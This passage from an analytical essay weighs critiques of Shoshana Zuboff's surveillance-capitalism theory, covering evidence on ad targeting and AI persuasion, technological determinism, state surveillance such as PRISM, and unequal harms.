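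One of the four researchers works for Meta, which has an interest in showing that its data are valuable. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the sample was large and the assignment was random. In a 2023 presentation of earlier results, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, the researchers also warned that advertising prices might change if every advertiser lost the data at once, and that platforms might find new ways to target people.

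In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them, and the industry expected most users to refuse. The change was a real-world test of what happens when many advertisers lose data at once. Meta estimated that it would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022. Meta's revenue fell by about 1% that year and grew by 16% the next. Many other things affected those figures, but they suggest that tracking was valuable to Meta and that the company could adapt to having less of it. The episode also supports Doctorow's argument, because Apple imposed the change through its control of the App Store, without needing to predict anyone's behavior.

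### Does it help to know someone's personality?

Zuboff worries less about well-chosen product advertisements than about companies exploiting people's personalities. The main evidence that companies can do this comes from field experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues in 2017, which reached over 3.5 million people on Facebook. The researchers used people's Facebook likes to judge how extraverted or open to new experience they were, and wrote advertisements to suit. The matched advertisements produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* calls this an "impressive hint" of what others could do with such knowledge.

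In the experiment that measured purchases, about 3.1 million people saw an advertisement for a beauty retailer and 390 of them, or roughly one in 8,000, bought something. When purchases are this rare, a 50% increase can be well worth paying for even though almost everyone who sees the advertisement buys nothing.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also questioned whether matching had caused the increase. Facebook tries to show each competing advertisement to the users most likely to respond to it, not to random groups, so the matched advertisements may have reached people who were readier to buy. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) shows that the problem, known as *divergent delivery*, still affects the tests that platforms offer advertisers. A company can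 use such a test to find out which advertisement will do better on that platform under the same settings, but it can't safely conclude that the winning message is more persuasive.

Researchers can avoid divergent delivery by choosing for themselves who sees each advertisement. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes experiments that did this with real political advertisements from Facebook in the UK. Participants found the advertisements that suited their personalities more persuasive, and a warning about the targeting did not remove the difference. This supports a modest version of the influence claim, though rating an advertisement as persuasive does not show that it would change one's vote. The warning's failure to remove the advantage also raises a doubt about Zuboff's argument that behavior modification depends on keeping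 people unaware of it.

A small average effect could hide a larger effect on some people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) points out that experiments on digital campaigns often find no effect on average, and cites a large experiment that found effects only in certain groups. This is a fair point, since targeting is meant to reach the people whom a message will move. But a researcher who checks enough groups will find an effect in one of them by chance, so such results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

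Conversations with AI systems are a more demanding test, because a chatbot can adapt its argument to the person as they talk. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which is now an old model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the models' effect on political opinions. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to include a lot of information in its answers, had a much larger effect.

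The larger study deserves more weight. It suggests that AI may greatly strengthen the claim that companies can influence people, but also that they may become very good at changing minds without the vast records of behavior that Zuboff regards as the source of their power.

### Harm without much influence

Zuboff's defenders can argue that data collection is harmful even if it gives companies little influence. Bhagwat's *The Data War* (2025) notes that many privacy advocates object to platforms collecting personal data at all, even if the platforms never share it, and that any large store of data may leak. Companies also find new uses for data they already hold. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now uses off-site data to choose what appears in people's feeds and to inform its AI's answers, as well as to target advertisements.

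Targeted advertising can cause harm through the choice of audience, even when the advertisement is unpersuasive. *Societal Consequences of Data Driven Advertising* observes that data let advertisers decide who hears about an opportunity. If a company shows a job advertisement only to people under forty, older workers lose a chance at the job. The paper also observes that people who feel watched may resign themselves to being watched.

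Zuboff makes her own version of this argument in *Caveat Usor*. She calls the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them *epistemic inequality*. Her main example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Years after he had settled a foreclosure, a Google search for his name still brought up the notice. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice recognized a right to have such links removed. Costeja González had a good complaint even though Google had not steered his behavior or sold a prediction about him. But Zuboff also argues that unequal knowledge produces unequal power over people, and only evidence about influence can settle how much power it produces.

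An attempt at manipulation can also be wrong when it fails. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities. A company that waits until a teenager feels worthless before showing her a jacket seems to treat her badly whether or not she buys it. That is a good reason to forbid the practice, but it doesn't support the control claim.

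The philosopher Peter Königs argues in *In Defense of "Surveillance Capitalism"* (2024) that critics have exaggerated the harms of the business model, including manipulation and the loss of privacy, and have overlooked the benefits of the services it funds. The podcast episode *Surveillance Capitalism: Myth or Reality?* (2025) presents his case as a challenge to the prevailing view of Big Tech.

The Meta experiment gives Königs some support. Losing off-site data hurt small advertisers most, and they often have the most trouble finding customers. Wernerfelt and colleagues also checked purchases six months later and found that advertising with off-site data had produced more long-term customers per dollar. Because people who feel tricked into buying something don't usually come back, many of these advertisements probably showed people things they wanted.

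But the same researchers say they cannot judge whether society is better off, because they did not measure how much the people Meta tracks value their privacy. Zuboff and Königs both need an answer to that question. If a typical advertiser gains six more customers for every $1,000 by using off-site data, Königs has to show that this gain, and the free services it helps to fund, are worth tracking everyone else who saw the advertisement and bought nothing.

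## Technological determinism and the role of the state

Some of Zuboff's critics think she makes surveillance capitalism look inevitable, and others think she leaves governments out of her account. The two objections are connected because if companies cannot stop themselves from collecting data, someone else has to stop them, and many governments want the data too.

### Puppet and puppet master

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society follows. Zuboff rejects it. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she calls technology the puppet and "the economic orientation" the puppet master. When the public learned in 2009 that Google kept search histories indefinitely, Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff objects that Schmidt was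 passing off a commercial decision as a technical necessity. She adds that it is easy to imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but impossible to imagine the reverse.

A little technological determinism remains in Zuboff's view of computers. She told Naughton (2019), in *'The goal is to automate us'*, that information technology is "always turning the world into information". In the mid-1990s she formulated three laws: everything that can be automated will be, everything that can be informated will be, and all digital data that can be used for surveillance and control will be. But when she restates them in 2022, all three assume the dominant economic paradigm, and the third holds only if there are no laws, contracts or other rules against it. On this view, computers produce the records, while politics and economics determine who uses them. That seems right, since a paper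 mill run by computer leaves a record that a mill run by hand does not.

The charge of determinism has more force against Zuboff's account of companies. She writes that surveillance capitalism is "compelled by economic imperatives". In a passage that Naughton quotes, she says that demanding privacy from surveillance capitalists is like asking a giraffe to shorten its neck, because the demand threatens the basic mechanisms of their survival. But Google's founders had choices. By Zuboff's own account, they disliked advertising and had planned to sell search licenses to other companies, but changed course when investors threatened to leave. With more patient investors or a bigger market for licenses, Google might have developed differently.

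Sam DiBella, who reviewed the book for LSE, fears that it will leave readers paralyzed. He regrets that Zuboff left out hopeful cases, such as the employees whose walkouts ended Google's work with the US military. The walkouts show that a company can give way to pressure from inside, but not that Google would give up its main source of income, since it could drop a military contract and go on selling advertisements. The giraffe comparison may therefore be roughly right about the core business, though it is wrong about much else.

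In New Left Review, Lucas argues that Zuboff reduces technology to economic ends. If he is right, her theory is economically rather than technologically deterministic, because it implies that once a company earns its money by predicting behavior, competition determines most of what it does next. This would be awkward for Zuboff, who according to DiBella distances herself from Marxism partly to avoid economic determinism.

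Zuboff argues that because surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, democracies can constrain it through law and may even outlaw it. This is not a contradiction, since someone can believe that factories will pollute for as long as polluting is cheap and also that a law can make it expensive. But her whole case against inevitability therefore depends on what governments are willing to do.

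DiBella sees a different inconsistency in Zuboff's argument, which is that she rejects inevitability but has written a history driven by ideology. Zuboff provided more evidence for this reading in 2022, when she attributed Washington's hands-off approach to the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. She traced Friedman's influence from the Reagan White House to a 1997 Clinton administration paper on electronic commerce, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead". But a history driven by ideas need not be inevitable, since politicians can change their minds.

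The bigger problem is that ideology may not explain what the government did. Zuboff cites the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who found that US authorities deliberately encouraged internet companies by reducing their legal risks, which he describes as a cobbled-together industrial policy. A government with an industrial policy is pursuing its own goals rather than simply submitting to the market.

Zuboff's 2022 article is more deterministic than her earlier work in one respect. She divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages, each of which lays the groundwork for the next. Companies first turn behavior into a commodity, then concentrate the knowledge and computing power needed to use it, then steer behavior remotely, and finally dominate governments. She allows that such an institutional order can break down, but she also says that surveillance capitalism and democracy are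 in a "death match" that only one can win.

Some figures in the same article suggest a less dramatic outcome. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that advertising auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, compared with 376 times in Europe, where data protection laws are much stricter. Zuboff cites these estimates as evidence that current laws reduce the practice without ending it. That is true, but a reduction of about half is large, even if some of the gap comes from differences between the two advertising markets. If ordinary regulation can do that much, democracy and surveillance capitalism could probably coexist, uncomfortably, for a long time.

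### What governments wanted

Lucas thinks Zuboff treats the state as neutral and passive, an institution that follows business and occasionally passes bad laws. He finds strikingly little in the book about PRISM, the program through which the US National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies, or about Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In his view, states have usually led major technological change, including in computing, networking and weapons. States also gathered information on their populations long before computers. Punch-card machines then automated this work, including for Nazi concentration camps and the US internment of Japanese Americans.

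Lucas's most interesting example is TRW, an American aerospace, electronics and data-processing company. In the 1970s, about thirty years before Google earned a profit, TRW gathered data on tens of millions of consumers and sold it to potential lenders. It was also closely involved with the CIA. Lucas doesn't show that the CIA used the credit files, so the case is better evidence of a close relationship than of joint surveillance.

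Foster and McChesney include the state in their account from the start, tracing the demand for information about people to military spending as well as marketing. They therefore do not need to explain how companies and intelligence agencies came together after 2001. But their theory is less useful for explaining why a search engine, rather than a defense contractor such as TRW, ended up with such detailed records.

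Zuboff herself argues that the US government tolerated corporate data collection after September 11, 2001, because its intelligence agencies wanted the data. She calls this *surveillance exceptionalism*. In 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission had concluded that self-regulation was not enough and had proposed a federal privacy law. Peter Swire, the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, recalls that Congress lost interest in regulating how companies used information after the attacks. The agencies had another reason to leave the companies alone. The legal scholar Jack Balkin explains that the Constitution limits what the government may collect itself but gives little or no protection to information on private servers.

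There is strong evidence that US intelligence agencies wanted the data. Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, told a conference in March 2013 that the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever", and acknowledged what Google and Facebook contributed. Later that year, Edward Snowden leaked the documents that exposed the NSA's PRISM program. Barton Gellman, who broke the PRISM story, later concluded that the NSA shared more information from American internet companies than from any other source.

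It is harder to show that Congress would have passed a privacy law if the September 11 attacks had not happened. The Clinton administration had already left privacy to the industry in 1997, and Congress still had not passed basic federal protections when Zuboff was writing in 2022. The attacks may well have ended a real chance of legislation, but resistance to it began before them and continued long afterward.

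When Zuboff later cited her 2019 book on surveillance exceptionalism, she pointed to ten of its almost 700 pages, so Lucas's complaint about proportion was reasonable. In her 2022 article, she gives the intelligence agencies much more attention and discusses PRISM directly. This answers part of his criticism, although she does not mention Lucas or any other critic of her book in that discussion. Lucas wanted an account of what governments had built themselves, but she still describes a government that tolerated and used what companies had built.

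Naughton defends concentrating on companies on the grounds that most democracies have at least some oversight of state surveillance and almost none of private surveillance. PRISM weakens this defense. Gellman points out that while the program was secret, nobody could challenge it in court and Congress faced no public pressure over it. Formal oversight therefore did little to help the people whose data the NSA was collecting.

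China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens for their behavior, is a harder case for Zuboff, and Lucas finds her unsure how to treat it. She presents it as a logical conclusion of the quest for certainty, but doubts its relevance because it aims at social rather than commercial results and comes from a non-democratic culture. If a government can use similar technology for its own purposes, economic logic is not the only force directing that technology. Zuboff seems to have moved toward accepting this. In 2022 she wrote that the Chinese state had deliberately developed digital systems for authoritarian rule since at least 2010 and was exporting them to dozens of countries.

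### Whom surveillance harms

Leaving out the state also affects whom the book presents as victims. In *Sounding the Flat Alarm*, the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute argues that surveillance puts immigrants, minorities and workers most at risk, and that Zuboff writes mainly for and about middle-class consumers. A theory about predicting clicks explains little about tracking people who cross borders, forecasting crime or monitoring warehouse workers. Amrute says these practices require analyzing how corporate and government surveillance overlap, which she thinks the book "studiously avoids".

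That last phrase is too strong, given the pages on surveillance exceptionalism, but Amrute is right that Zuboff describes an undifferentiated public. In her article on collective action, Zuboff contrasts the twentieth century's struggle between capital and labor with a new one between surveillance capital and whole societies, "right down to each individual member". She also writes that "we are the native peoples now". The comparison puts a well-paid American with a smart speaker in the same position as people who lost their land to colonizers, and makes it hard to ask whether the descendants of colonized people face more surveillance today than other users do.

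Amrute draws on Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*, a history of surveillance and slavery. Browne argues that the surveillance of white people grew out of long experimentation on Black people, who developed ways of avoiding detection. If so, Zuboff's warning comes late for many people, and her account of resistance leaves out those with the most experience of escaping surveillance. Zuboff instead calls for a "right to sanctuary", using the thick walls of her rebuilt house as a metaphor. Amrute asks who will be able to afford such walls. She cites the legal scholar Stacy-Ann Elvy, who warns that if people can sell their personal data, the poor will have to sell while the rich can decline.

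Amrute and Zuboff are closer on the sale of data than Amrute suggests. Amrute says the book leans toward data protection rather than asking whether companies should collect the data at all. Yet Zuboff asked Naughton what the point of owning data "that should not exist in the first place" was, and compared data ownership to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old may work. A complete ban on collection would protect poor people as well as rich ones, provided it also applied to governments and employers.

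Zuboff's 2022 article gives an example of unequal harm. The categories that advertisers can use in online auctions include "Pregnancy" and "Women's Health". For most people these might mean some unwelcome advertisements, but Zuboff points out that the same data could help someone stalk women seeking abortions, at a time when many American states have made abortion a crime. The company collects the same information about a woman whether or not her state has done so, but the law there largely determines how dangerous that information is. Lucas can ignore an advertisement but not the police, and he makes the general point when he asks why it should matter that Facebook shows him creepy advertisements if that is all it does with his data.

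### Abolition and the state

By 2022 the failure of democratic governments had become central to Zuboff's theory. She argued that in the 1990s they offered no political vision of a digital society, and that companies filled the void. She no longer thought regulation could fix the result. She reasoned that if surveillance capitalism's basic operations are catastrophic for democracy, governments should abolish them rather than manage their effects one at a time.

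Zuboff's own evidence makes abolishing surveillance capitalism look difficult. She cites Fred Cate and James Dempsey's study of 13 countries, including France, Germany, India and the United States, which found that all 13 governments collected data in bulk from private companies. Some US agencies also buy location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Abolition would require these governments to give up a valuable source of intelligence. Lucas had already argued that any serious challenge to surveillance capital would also challenge the surveillance state.

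Zuboff could answer that different parts of a government have conflicting aims. The Federal Trade Commission wanted privacy rules while the CIA wanted data, and voters could strengthen one against the other. Lucas, who calls the state "a differentiated terrain", would probably agree. But the main political problem would then be how to defeat the security agencies within government, and Zuboff says much more about lobbying by companies than about lobbying by those agencies.

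Companies also sometimes overrule governments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several governments wanted contact-tracing apps that would send data to a central server. Apple and Google supported only a decentralized design, which kept most of the information on people's phones. Zuboff says the companies used their control of infrastructure to subjugate democratic governments. The dispute does show that the state power Lucas describes has limits. But the companies' design gave governments less data about their citizens, and many privacy researchers preferred it for that reason. This case is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats every gain in corporate power as a gain for surveillance.

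Zuboff has since extended the theory to AI. The Spanish newspaper El País headlined a December 2025 interview with her view that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". This is plausible for companies that train models on data people never agreed to give them. In an earlier op-ed, Zuboff described a Microsoft database of 10 million face images, taken from the internet without people's knowledge, supposedly for academic research. IBM and the US and Chinese militaries used it. But AI companies that earn money from subscriptions fall outside her definition. To include them, Zuboff would have to define surveillance capitalism mainly by the taking of data rather than the sale of predictions.

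Zuboff (2026) returns to the failure of governments in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*. She recalls that Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become president of the European Commission, gave her the Axel Springer award in 2019 and promised that Europe would put rights and the rule of law first. At the time, Zuboff writes, Europe was the only power able to stop the slide into "digital dystopia". According to the summary printed above the essay, corporate leaders are responsible for a worldwide collapse of democracy, and societies must abolish business practices that do unacceptable harm to people, as they did with child labor and slavery.

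Zuboff's comparison with child labor makes her case less dependent on how well targeted advertising works, since people object to child labor whether or not the children are productive. But lawmakers could ban child labor because they could define it. Zuboff would need an equally clear definition of the data collection she wants to abolish, and her concept of behavioral surplus does not yet provide one.

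The essay's headline refers to "Big Tech's totalitarians-for-profit", which seems to conflict with Zuboff's 2019 book, where she wrote that instrumentarian power needs no terror or compulsion and operates without regard to whether people conform. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so the phrase is weak evidence that she has dropped the distinction between instrumentarian and totalitarian power. She had also used very strong language in 2019, when she told Naughton that surveillance capitalism was "a form of tyranny".

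Zuboff's 2022 article contains better evidence of a change, a warning that state and corporate power could fuse into a new kind of surveillance state. Her original distinction depended largely on companies having no police or prisons. Governments have both, and if one used company records to decide whom to arrest, people would have good reason to fear even data that had never led anyone to buy anything.
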